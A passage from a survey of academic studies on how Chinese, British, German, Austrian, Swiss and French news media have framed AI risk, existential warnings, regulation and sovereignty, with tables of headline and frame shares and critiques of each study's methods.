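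Much of its language comes from Xi's July speech, including the galloping horse, the machines that begin to think and the danger of a new historical injustice. The sentence on human survival goes beyond the passages of the speech that Qing and Xinhua quote. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, and adds that some people may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The journal belongs to the Central Committee, so its editors are very unlikely to have printed the sentence by accident, but permission to print a warning does not imply a decision to act on it.

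*Qiushi* repeated the warning on 27 November, when its website divided the essay into three shorter articles and posted them within half a minute. The first, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the challenges, contains the sentence word for word. The sentence is missing from 求是网's *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026), on gaps in governance, and 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), on remedies. Each article reproduces a different part of the original, so the omissions don't suggest that *Qiushi* had reconsidered the warning. But someone who read only the third would learn that AI must remain under human control, and not that human survival might depend on it. Because *Qiushi* was only quoting itself, the repetition is weaker evidence of official policy than a repeat in *People's Daily* would be.

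The American press seems to have given the essay little attention, and the English-language discussion was mostly among specialists. An American who relied on newspapers would probably have read about the "fear-mongering" but not the warning.

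## British coverage from 2018 to the Bletchley summit and after

Researchers have examined British coverage of AI in several periods between 2007 and the end of 2023, shortly after the government hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In 2018, the British press covered AI mainly as a business story. By the spring of 2023, warnings of danger were the most common type of headline about AI.

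### An industry story

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. In a later summary for Nieman Lab, Nielsen reported that nearly 60% of the news articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. The 33% figure apparently counts each source once, so if the same few chief executives were quoted repeatedly while most academics appeared only once, companies would have supplied well over a third of the quotations.

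Journalists often repeated companies' claims about AI and presented the technology as a solution to many kinds of public problems, but said little about the disagreements over its effects. Brennen and Nielsen thought this made AI look like a private commercial matter and played down what governments could do. They also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

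A second study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, examines how British news portrayed general AI. Using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts build up an idea, it finds that journalists shape expectations of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer. The study calls the result "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can supposedly solve nearly any problem.

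If a newspaper runs separate articles on software that reads X-rays, software that drafts contracts and a program that beats a Go champion, and calls each of them just "AI", a reader may picture one system that can do everything, even though each does a single job.

That picture is optimistic, but it also contains half of the argument for existential risk, the belief that AI can do almost anything. A reader who accepts this only has to add that people could lose control of AI. A close reading of articles can't show whether British readers drew that conclusion.

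### Headlines in early 2023

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI that British news outlets published between 1 January and 30 May 2023. They developed six themes from the headlines, without a fixed list in advance. The largest theme, "impending danger", contained 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained a product or how AI works, 13% described something useful AI could do, and 11% described its failures or misuse. Most of the rest were jokes and journalists' experiments with chatbots.

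The 37% includes headlines about dangers other than extinction. One printed example, from the *Daily Mail*, is about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk, and another, from the *Independent*, is about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins don't say how many of the 248 headlines resembled the *Independent*'s. They call some of the danger headlines sensational because imminent destruction did not seem to them an accurate account of the risks, so the label reflects their judgement of AI as much as of newspapers.

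The table gives each outlet's figures, recalculated from the published counts. The political labels come from a 2017 survey of how people rated the newspapers.

| Outlet | Leaning | Headlines | Impending danger | Failures and misuse | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Times* | Right | 109 | 47% | 0% | 15% |
| *The Telegraph* | Right | 132 | 34% | 11% | 14% |
| *Daily Mail* | Right | 33 | 27% | 21% | 15% |
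| *The Independent* | Centre | 166 | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| *Daily Star* | Centre | 42 | 50% | 12% | 19% |
| *The Guardian* | Left | 97 | 32% | 14% | 5% |
| Other outlets | Not rated | 92 | 40% | 5% | 23% |

Roe and Perkins found little political polarisation, and the counts support this. The danger theme accounts for 38% of headlines in the three right-leaning papers combined and 32% in *The Guardian*, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples this small. Adding failures and misuse brings both shares to 46%. *The Times* and *The Telegraph*, which share a political label, differ from each other by more than the right-leaning group differs from *The Guardian*.

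The split of 2018 may still have persisted, because the two studies measured different things. Brennen and Nielsen compared the topics that outlets emphasised, while Roe and Perkins sorted headlines mainly by whether they warned, explained or praised. A *Telegraph* headline about China overtaking the West and a *Guardian* headline about racist algorithms could both count as impending danger. Roe and Perkins also studied only headlines from a short period, and they accept that the size of their dataset may explain why they saw less polarisation.

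Some of the coding is doubtful too. The study counts no *Times* headlines under failures and misuse, yet one of its own examples of that theme is a *Times* headline about a chatbot that failed a philosophy exam. If the coders put other *Times* headlines of this kind under danger, the newspaper's 47% for that theme is too high. The *Daily Mail*'s total of 33 headlines in five months looks low given how much its website publishes, so the database probably lacked much of its online output.

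Editors also write headlines to attract readers, and may exaggerate what the article says. Brennen and Nielsen analysed reporting, while Roe and Perkins analysed only headlines, so it is risky to conclude from the two studies that British journalism turned from promotion to alarm in five years.

The timing of the increase is more reliable. There were 38 headlines in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. About three-fifths of the total rise came between January and February, before the pause letter, so newspapers were already writing much more about AI when that spring's warnings came. Roe and Perkins don't break down their themes by month, so their study can't show whether danger took up a growing share of the coverage.

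### Existential risk before the summit

The idea that AI might end humanity had appeared occasionally in British newspapers for years. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". British newspapers had published about 200 since 2007, or roughly one a month across the national and regional press. Roe and Perkins found almost as many headlines on AI in May 2023 alone.

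Nerlich's search probably missed many relevant articles, such as those that used "existential threat", "extinction" or "wipe out humanity" but not the exact phrase "existential risk". Academics and campaigners favour "existential risk", so the search may also have selected for articles in which they were the main sources.

Even so, Nerlich's account is useful for showing who spoke about AI risk in the press. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. He and the centre dominated the coverage for some time afterwards. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, appeared throughout, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave prominent warnings in 2014 and 2015. Musk appeared regularly from 2015. By the time Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, British reporters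 had been quoting professors at Oxford and Cambridge on the subject for a decade.

Not all of these experts agreed with the warnings of 2023. Five days after the extinction statement, *The Independent* quoted Rees as saying that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not cause human extinction.

### Bletchley and the missing count

Existential risk was prominent in British news in the months before the summit. It is much harder to say whether it became central to AI coverage, and for how long, because nobody seems to have published a month-by-month count that runs through November 2023. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting data on the day the extinction statement came out, and Nerlich searched nine days later.

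*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) has the only British sample that includes the summit. The sample contains 240 newspaper and website articles, published between 13 March and 31 December 2023, about generative AI (AI that produces text or images). Misinformation and existential threat were the two most common concerns, which is good evidence that existential risk was more than a fringe subject in 2023.

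However, the study pools all ten months, so it can't separate coverage of the summer's warnings from coverage during the week of the summit. The search also required "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening lines. The government's preferred term for the summit was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so the sample would miss reports that used only that term. The study may therefore understate the summit's effect.

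Graves-Sandriman's result may be compatible with the seemingly inconsistent 9% that Allaham and colleagues found for existential risks in their mostly British sample of European articles on AI harms. That sample covers all kinds of AI and runs from ten months before ChatGPT to October 2024. Both results would make sense if existential risk had a high peak in 2023 and was a minor subject for most of the remaining period, but they would be hard to reconcile if it had stayed at the centre of British coverage until October 2024.

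Research on more recent coverage is thin. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* found that British newspapers focused on job loss, which is consistent with a shift away from extinction risk but is not a measurement of one. Leotescu (2026), in *Media Representations of AI*, examines two months of reporting by one publicly funded British outlet. This is a useful addition because most existing studies cover newspapers, but two months from one newsroom can't show a trend.

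### Government warnings and journalists' choices

A rise in coverage of extinction in 2023 could have come from journalists taking the idea more seriously or from the government talking about it more. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023 to discuss how severe the existential risk was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June, Sunak announced one and put a government AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against rushing to build artificial general intelligence.

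Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that a sense of crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity changed Britain's approach to AI governance. The study covers policymakers rather than newspapers, but if it is right, public alarm in the spring probably helped bring about the summit, which then gave reporters new official warnings to quote.

On 8 June, many newspapers reported a remark by one of Sunak's advisers that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. Reporters could hardly have ignored it, because the source was official. Little of the qualification remains in a cartoon that Nerlich describes from around this time. One man in a pub tells another that AI could kill humans within two years, so at least they can stop worrying about climate change.

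In a speech on 26 October, the week before the summit, Sunak listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud as risks from AI, then quoted the extinction statement. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this and that he did not want to be alarmist. Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) included both the warning and the reassurance, but the headline used only the warning.

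A government discussion paper for the summit found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though government experts called such a threat "highly unlikely". The business newspaper City AM covered the paper in *No10*, under a headline saying that Downing Street could not rule out the threat. The article opened by saying that AI had the potential to wipe out the human race and gave the experts' view later. The idea of an existential threat came from the government, but City AM's ordering of the material determined how likely the threat would seem to someone who read only the top of the article.

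Two reports can't show how common this was. A proper study would record who raises the danger in each article, whether anyone disputes it, and whether it appears in the headline. It would also exclude articles prompted by a speech, an official paper or the summit. If existential risk still took up a larger share of the remaining articles in December than in January, journalists were probably bringing it up on their own initiative. Brennen and Nielsen recorded the occasion and sources of articles in 2018, so the method already exists.

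In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) asks who promotes the idea of AI as an existential risk in British news and whose views are missing. Horváthová closely reads a small selection of articles from significant moments in the debate. The articles were chosen because they dealt with existential risk, so they can't show how much attention the subject received. The dissertation is more useful for its ideas about power and science fiction than as evidence about the British press.

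### Generative AI compared with big data

British newspapers may greet every new digital technology with the same mixture of excitement and worry. Graves-Sandriman's study helps test this by applying the same method to 248 articles, published between 2011 and 2023, on big data, the collection and analysis of very large data sets.

The method sorts frames into four categories: how journalists explain the technology, what they present as new about it, what it is like to use, and how they evaluate it. Graves-Sandriman read 20 articles on each technology closely to find themes, then searched all the articles for 235 related words and phrases. A manual check removed words that an article negated or questioned, so an article that mentioned extinction only to cast doubt on it would probably not count.

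| Category | Frame | Generative AI | Big data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Human-like | 14.6% | Not a frame |
| Explanation | Vast | Not a frame | 35.0% |
| Newness | Revolutionary | 63.8% | 32.1% |
| Newness | Advanced | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Use | Easy to use | 23.3% | 6.9%, too few to count as a frame |
| Evaluation | Important | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| Evaluation | Mainstream | 33.3% | Not a frame |

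The evaluation category also includes a "beneficial yet risky" frame for both technologies. Big data articles mentioned benefits and concerns about equally often, and the main concern was privacy. Generative AI articles mentioned concerns much more often than benefits. So the worry about AI in 2023 was more than a standard British reaction to new technology, although the comparison is imperfect because most of the big data period came before generative AI was in the news, and newspapers may have grown warier of technology companies in general.

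The articles on generative AI nevertheless contained more positive words than negative ones, and Graves-Sandriman found little criticism of the companies involved. Reporters could evidently warn of human extinction while describing the product as a revolution that anyone could use. Some of the business coverage of 2018 had continued alongside the new fears, and the two were compatible because a company's claim that its technology will change everything also makes the danger more believable.

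### Is the pattern British?

Studies of one country can follow changes over time, identify the people journalists quote and compare newspapers with different politics, but they can't show that their results are peculiar to that country. The changes in British coverage may just be part of a wider shift in English-language news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and articles focused more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger.

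British coverage doesn't stand out in its tone or risk categories either. In the six-country count, AI safety and failures accounted for almost the same share of articles on AI harms in British and American outlets.

Sources are a more promising place to look for a national difference. Britain, unlike most countries, had a prime minister who quoted the extinction statement in a speech and an Astronomer Royal who had been warning about existential risk for twenty years. Reporters in London could cover warnings of human extinction as domestic politics or as news from Cambridge, while reporters in Dublin or Toronto might have had to cover them as foreign news. Applying one codebook for sources to British, Irish and Canadian newspapers from 2023 would show whether this made a difference, without the need for translation.

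## German-language coverage of ethics, data protection and regulation

Business dominated German AI coverage before ChatGPT, and in the first months afterwards the most prominent risk was fake content. Catastrophe seems to have been a minor subject, at least until 2021. Ethics and regulation were minor subjects too, even though Germans have a reputation for worrying about privacy and rules more than about the end of humanity. In a bachelor's thesis comparing the German government's AI frames with those of four newspapers, Köstler describes a society that values data protection and is sceptical of AI's benefits.

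### German topics from 2018 to 2021

Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, applied a topic model to 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 that mentioned AI in the headline or introduction. The articles came from high-circulation national and regional outlets and from specialist technology media. The researchers named 25 topics. Seven concerned business, such as trade fairs, investment and smart speakers, and made up 32% of the coverage. The table shows the topics closest to ethics, regulation and catastrophe.

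| Topic | Average share of an article | Articles mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 4.97% | 109 |
| AI in fiction | 4.20% | 85 |
| Guidelines and regulation | 4.18% | 119 |
| Ethics | 3.75% | 31 |
| Social media | 3.75% | 55 |
| Future AI | 2.73% | 27 |
| Military | 2.35% | 45 |

"Future AI" covers the distant future, including utopias, dystopias and superintelligence. Regulation had a larger share than "Future AI", and more than four times as many articles were mainly about it. The article counts probably exaggerate the difference, because articles on regulation use distinctive words such as "Kommission", which make them easy for a topic model to identify. Robotics had a larger share than regulation (4.57%), but only 25 articles were mainly about it.

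Ethics was the topic of 31 articles, slightly more than the 27 on the distant future ("Future AI"). In the regional press, ethics had the smaller share, at 3.3% against 3.9%, though the published shares for the three types of outlet don't quite average out to the published total. Discussion of extinction must have been rarer than the "Future AI" figures suggest, since that topic also includes philosophical articles about consciousness. But some warnings of catastrophe may be in the military topic or a separate topic on new technologies, in which Elon Musk's ideas feature heavily.

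The study doesn't report what share of articles name a risk, and its regulation topic could include both articles that welcome the European Union's rules and articles that say they will ruin German industry. The title is also a little misleading, because articles about AI in novels, films and the television crime series *Tatort* took up more of the coverage than ethics did. These articles were mostly cultural coverage, such as film reviews, rather than warnings about AI.

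The model has no separate topic for data protection. The German abbreviation for the EU's data protection law, DSGVO, is among the distinctive words of the regulation topic, so the model evidently merged the two subjects. Zai and colleagues counted privacy concerns, along with misuse, on the negative side of their progress frame. Their low figure for ethics therefore excludes both privacy and regulation, which had its own frame. Neither study can show whether German-language journalists write unusually often about data protection, which is the most specific part of the stereotype.

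A study may miss some of the ethical debate because of its search terms. Kieslich and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Fischer and Puschmann, who searched for "algorithms" and "machine learning" as well as AI in more than 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020. Social and political topics made up 31.5% of that coverage and business 42.5%. In the newer study, politics, ethics and social media make up about 25%. German journalists may use the word "algorithms" when they write about discrimination and surveillance, and "AI" when they write about products.

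According to Zai and colleagues, Köstler and Ossewaarde identified a German frame that treats "ethical AI" as a fig leaf. Articles with this frame accused the government of using ethics in its AI strategy to calm a sceptical public, when it had no means of putting those ethics into practice. A count of ethics articles would include these, although their main complaint is about the government.

### Risks after ChatGPT

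Meißner (2024), in *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, hand-coded 560 articles published by major German online news outlets between November 2022 and April 2023. The articles mentioned opportunities more often than risks, and the most prominent risk was fake content. They mentioned technical solutions more than any other kind. This suggests that the press was not preoccupied with regulation, since it would then presumably have mentioned legal solutions most.

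The sample includes the month after the pause letter but ends before the extinction statement. Fake content could have ranked first even if extinction was a close second, so the ranking is weak evidence of how rarely extinction was discussed.

Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger covered a longer period, from November 2022 to July 2024. They used a language model to extend the coding from 460 articles to about 3,800 from 13 German newspapers. Bruns (2026) reported in *German News Coverage of Communicative AI* that the main risk frames were risks to information, risks to society and risk in general. Most articles leaned clearly towards either risk or progress, and few were ambivalent. Progress frames did not dominate overall.

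This could mean that German coverage became more critical after Meißner's sample ended, but the two studies also measured different things. If an article lists five uses for ChatGPT and then warns at length about invented facts, a count of opportunities and risks would include more opportunities, but a coder could reasonably give the article a risk frame. The AI anxiety index doesn't show a consistent trend in German coverage, since it fell at one of its two German papers and rose at the other.

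Both studies found concern about false or unreliable information, which isn't quite a matter of ethics, data protection or regulation, and isn't a catastrophic risk either. Kast and Bürger suggested that journalists who write about it may partly be defending the boundaries of their own profession. Newspapers sell reliable information, so they compete with machines that produce plausible falsehoods as well as reporting on them. If this is right, the emphasis has more to do with journalism than with Germany, and it should appear in other countries too.

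An extinction warning could count as a general risk or a risk to society in Kast and Bürger's scheme. The images published with AI articles offer some indirect evidence of how dramatic the coverage was. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues analysed 818 images published in six German print media in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that people were more common than robots. But *Robots and Code*, which examines selected articles in German quality media, describes a tendency to illustrate AI's potential dangers to society and humanity with robots, androids and computer code. The two findings are compatible if most AI articles are not about danger. An article about office software can be illustrated with a photograph of an office worker, but there are no photographs of superintelligence, so articles about it need another kind of image.

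### Who speaks in German articles

*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on sources. It covers 905 articles about text-generating AI published between November 2022 and 1 April 2024 in ten German newspapers and magazines, including *Bild*, *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and *taz*. The sample lacks the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, two of the country's most influential dailies. Software identified people named in the articles, and a coder classified everyone who was quoted. They found 1,247 speakers who commented on the technology, in 689 of the articles.

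Companies supplied 30.1% of the speakers and science 29.8%, compared with 11.9% from politics, 5.8% from education and 5.5% from culture. Counting the 54 scientists whose research depended on organisations with their own interests as company voices raises the companies' share to 34.4% and lowers that of science to 25.5%. Lüders and colleagues warn that some of those 54 may not have worked for companies.

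Meißner found that industry voices clearly dominated, which seems to contradict this near tie. His sample ended a year earlier and came from online outlets, and either difference could help explain the discrepancy. "Industry" is also a broad category that includes both the head of OpenAI and the owner of a small firm who tries ChatGPT on the company's correspondence. Between July and September 2023, about half of the company representatives in the newspaper sample spoke as users of the technology or people affected by it.

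The near tie between companies and scientists may not be peculiar to Germany. Zai and colleagues' hand-coded results pool American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. With journalists left out, the voices in them are about 36% economic, 31% scientific and 9% political, which is quite close to the German figures. Two other studies found a wider gap. In Brennen and Nielsen's British sample from 2018, industry supplied almost twice as many sources as academia. In Chuan and colleagues' American study, cited by Lüders and colleagues, 65% of articles had a business source and 29% a researcher. Newspapers everywhere may have turned to academics more as AI became a bigger subject.

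The type of speaker may still help explain the emphasis. In Kast and Bürger's study, company speakers tended to appear with progress frames, while politicians and scientists appeared more often with risk frames. This doesn't show that the speakers caused the framing, since a reporter who has already decided to write about fake news will probably call a professor rather than a company.

Lüders and colleagues also classified 301 speakers as experts in building AI, 150 as experts in how it works and 182 as experts who assess its consequences. Only about half of the last group were scientists, and the rest included novelists and representatives of charities and consumer groups. Few speakers came from civil society. Ramona Pop, of the federation of German consumer organisations, appeared four times, compared with 33 times for Musk and 32 for Sam Altman.

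This study has no category for data-protection authorities either. A data-protection commissioner would probably count as part of the public administration, and so be among the 11.9% of speakers classed as political. Even if commissioners made up a quarter of that group, they would be only 3% of all speakers. Quotations from regulators are therefore unlikely to have driven the coverage, although journalists can report an authority's decision without quoting anyone by name.

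Politicians were scarce in German coverage, although Zai and colleagues had expected state actors to be more prominent in Germany than in the United States, Britain or Switzerland, because parties usually dominate German public debates. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, an earlier version of the same research, Lüders, Promies and colleagues note that politicians were much more visible on Covid-19 and climate change than on AI. They suggest that the AI debate was still about novelty and experiment, and that politicians were unsure who was responsible for regulating a global technology.

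The pause letter briefly changed who spoke in press coverage. At first, most speakers were ordinary users or people whose work the technology affected. In April 2023, AI developers rose to 35% of speakers and experts on the technology's consequences to 18%, ahead of users and affected people at 15%. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have briefly led the press to see the technology as potentially dangerous rather than as a handy tool. They did not analyse the content of the statements, so the change could equally reflect articles that dismissed the letter.

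From July to September, the experts on consequences outnumbered the developers. Lüders and colleagues knew of no event that would explain this. Two possible causes are the extinction statement of 30 May and the European Parliament's vote in June on its version of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Even this shift in speakers therefore doesn't show whether the worry behind it was about catastrophe or regulation.

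### Austria and Switzerland

German newspapers are a poor guide to the German-language press as a whole. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, studied Austrian coverage of automation, algorithms, robotics and AI, and asked who is responsible when these technologies cause harm. Their examples of risks are lost jobs, bias and threats to security. Lüders and colleagues call the study the exception among earlier topic analyses, most of which found that business dominated. Austrian journalists may have focused less on industry, but the difference could also come from the study's design, since it set out to examine risk and responsibility and included algorithms and robots.

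The Swiss papers in Zai and colleagues' pooled sample are the *Tages-Anzeiger* and the tabloid *Blick*. Across that sample, civil-society speakers were the most critical group, and their view of AI was more apocalyptic than euphoric. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric. This is almost the opposite of Kast and Bürger's finding that German politicians were associated with risk frames. The articles in Zai and colleagues' sample all predate ChatGPT, so politicians may have changed their views, or the AI topics they discussed, once chatbots became common in schools.

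The 2024 *Jahrbuch Qualität der Medien* from fög, the University of Zurich's research centre on the public sphere, has a chapter on deepfakes. It covers news reports about them and how the Swiss population perceives them. The choice of subject fits the German concern with fake content, but it reflects the priorities of researchers as well as journalists.

### Coverage and the AI Act's timetable

German attention to regulation may just reflect the timing of European legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The articles studied by Meißner, by Lüders and colleagues, and by Kast and Bürger all date from that period, and Kieslich and colleagues' sample overlaps with its first months. Kast and Bürger's sample, the latest of the four, ends the month before the law entered into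 force.

The older data partly support this objection. In the outlets Kieslich and colleagues studied, the number of AI articles rose from 255 in the first quarter of 2021 to 373 in the second, when the Commission published its proposal. Coverage had also peaked shortly after the German government released its AI strategy in late 2018, and political topics were especially prominent then. Regional newspapers reacted most strongly to events. Their output on AI fell by more than three-quarters between early 2019 and the end of 2020, as the pandemic dominated the news.

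By contrast, the share of coverage about ethical and social topics stayed low and fairly steady throughout the four years, including the three before the Commission's proposal. The timing of the proposal can therefore explain why journalists wrote about regulation when they did, but not why they wrote relatively little about ethics.

Media outside Germany also paid attention to regulation. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI. Coverage peaked in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024, which the report attributes to new technology, geopolitics and regulatory developments. Regulation and ethical concerns were among the main topics. A German newspaper that wrote about the AI Act in those months was following an international news story. A comparison with American or Chinese newspapers would have to exclude articles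 about EU legislation before attributing the difference in coverage to German culture.

The superintelligence warnings of 2025 and 2026 offer a cleaner test, because the main negotiations over the AI Act had ended by then. A sample that stops in July 2024 can't show how German newspapers covered them. The monitoring project behind Kieslich and colleagues' study, CAIS's *MeMo:KI*, could show this because it has analysed AI articles in 34 of Germany's most widely read print and online outlets every month since 2021. It would need a separate category for loss of human control, since its 2022 analysis put superintelligence and utopia in the same topic.

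## Sovereignty and competitiveness in French and other European coverage

European journalists can frame the AI Act in terms of sovereignty, as a defence against American technology companies, or in terms of competitiveness, as a handicap for European ones. Both frames support favourable coverage of Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models, when it releases a good product. They would support different judgments if Mistral sold a large stake to an American investor, because the sale would help Mistral compete but give a foreigner some control over it.

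The competitiveness and sovereignty frames can each push catastrophe out of an article. If AI is a race, slowing down means losing, so safety rules look like a disadvantage. In the sovereignty frame, the problem is who owns the technology rather than the technology itself, which can leave the impression that a dangerous system would be acceptable if Europeans had built it. A sense that AI is unstoppable may also push catastrophe out, because the obvious remaining question is who will lead. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in three newspapers, including the Dutch *De Volkskrant*, from June 2020 to September 2023. All three presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

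Coverage framed around sovereignty or competitiveness can also address catastrophic risk. A government that can't inspect an American model can't check whether it is safe, so fear of losing control of AI is a reason to want European expertise. A journalist can report that the AI race is dangerous because companies may skip safety tests to keep up.

To show displacement, researchers would have to compare how often catastrophe comes up in similar articles with and without these frames. The French and Spanish studies mostly show how much attention each subject received.

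### The French press from 2012 to 2022

Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, analysed 13,795 articles from nine French national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. The newspaper sample runs from January 2012 to June 2022, so it predates ChatGPT. Software grouped passages that shared vocabulary, and Tsimpoukis treated each group as a frame.

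Experts' warnings became prominent in the French press in 2015, after an open letter on autonomous weapons whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The government became prominent in the coverage in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy and the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on AI. Between 2016 and 2019, frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the newspaper text. Frames about the international economy and the American and Chinese technology giants made up another 18%.

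Macron wanted France to become a "start-up nation", and his AI strategy also stressed digital sovereignty. Tsimpoukis sees both ideas in the coverage after 2018 but doesn't measure them separately. Separating them with the software would probably be difficult, because articles praising a French start-up for its profits use many of the same words as articles praising it for its independence.

The choice of newspapers also favours economic subjects. Half of the articles come from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, and only 2% come from the left-wing *L'Humanité*.

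To find the dominant actors, Tsimpoukis looked for people and organisations that often appeared in the same articles. Coverage from 2016 to 2019 had four large clusters: technology companies, French politicians together with EU institutions, carmakers, and defence and aerospace companies. A much smaller cluster contained *L'Humanité*, the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

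Tsimpoukis concludes that industry and government monopolised the debate. This is probably too strong, because a count of names includes companies that an article only criticises. The same problem inflated the politicians' share in Zai and colleagues' automated analysis. Coverage grew when the government announced its plans and companies launched products, which is better evidence of their influence, although no French newspaper could reasonably have ignored a national AI strategy.

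From 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about business, innovation and national policy. Surveillance was the main alternative to economic coverage, so catastrophe might have remained a minor subject even if French newspapers had written less about start-ups.

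Other voices were more prominent on social media. On X, people who followed technology and business news formed the largest group between 2016 and 2019, with 37% of users, while the group around government accounts had 4%. On Facebook, an apocalyptic frame made up 5.23% of the text in the same period, but it came mostly from pages about mysticism and literature. One post listed an AI takeover alongside zombies, mutants and extraterrestrials, and had little in common with AI researchers' warnings. From 2020 to 2022, conspiracy theories made up 9.38% of the Facebook text, and some linked AI to vaccines.

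### Open models and national champions

Coverage of open-weight AI models is a good test of whether one article can address both sovereignty and catastrophic risk. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a European business can run the model without depending on that developer. But the developer can't recall the model or stop anyone from removing its safeguards, which can increase the risk of misuse.

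*One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, by Paris, Guo and Moon, examined 223 articles on open models published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 104 came from four American newspapers, 65 from *Le Monde* and 54 from *China Daily*. About two-thirds of the articles (147) mentioned a benefit to society, 71 mentioned a risk to society, and 59 mentioned a benefit to the companies themselves.

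Forty-two articles included autonomy among the benefits. This category covers national sovereignty, but also freedom from large companies, control over one's data and creative freedom. The study doesn't break the figure down by country, so it can't show whether *Le Monde* emphasized sovereignty more than American newspapers did.

The risk categories are just as broad. "Misuse", which appeared in 44 articles, covers biological weapons as well as scams and deepfakes. "Lack of control", which appeared in 23, means that a developer can't control a model after releasing it, not that the model escapes human control.

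Paris and colleagues found that French coverage overrepresented the French company Mistral, while American coverage overrepresented Meta. In *China Daily*, 56% of the articles were mainly about a company or the release of a model. About 65% of its articles appeared after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, compared with 20% of *Le Monde*'s. *China Daily* was also the only newspaper that never mentioned the debate over whether models should be open.

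Some of this coverage is ordinary local news. French reporters can interview Mistral's founders more easily than Meta's, and their readers may be more interested in them. Companies also try to influence coverage directly. Meta, for example, paid *The New York Times* to publish an article in favour of open models.

Dependence on foreign technology appears mainly as an argument for open models. Some articles said that open models keep a company from being locked into a competitor's or another country's technology. In an opinion piece, *USA Today* used competitiveness to argue against restrictions, warning that the United States would risk ceding ground to China if it stamped out open AI. This argument comes close to displacement because it applies however dangerous open models are. Catastrophe still came up in the debate, as when a *Wall Street Journal* article compared making AI open to making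 the Manhattan Project open.

*Le Monde* put the risks and benefits of openness in separate articles more often than *The New York Times* did. A regular reader of *Le Monde* would have seen both, but a researcher who counted frames article by article might conclude that one had displaced the other.

### Four newspapers in January 2024

Comparisons of French-language newspapers with those of other countries began on a very small scale. For *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Duberry and Hamidi (2021) coded 35 articles that five outlets published over 30 days. They found *The New York Times* more optimistic about AI, and *Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, *Politico Europe* and the Swiss *Le Temps* more balanced. Europe was then at the peak of the first wave, while the United States was not yet badly affected, and they argue that the framing of AI followed the course of the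 pandemic. The result is therefore weak evidence of European attitudes to AI in general.

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, used a larger sample of 290 texts from January 2024 that mentioned AI, drawn from one newspaper each in Belgium, France, Spain and Portugal. They found 271 statements about risk and sorted them into 14 categories. The most common was manipulation of public opinion (25%), followed by "general disarray and uncertainty" and misappropriation of content (13% each), and job disruption (12%).

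| Newspaper | Leading risks | General disarray and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Le Figaro* (France) | Manipulation of public opinion 42%; four others at 10% each, including job disruption and loss of privacy | 2% |
| *El País* (Spain) | Manipulation of public opinion 25%; general disarray 22%; job disruption 16% | 22% |
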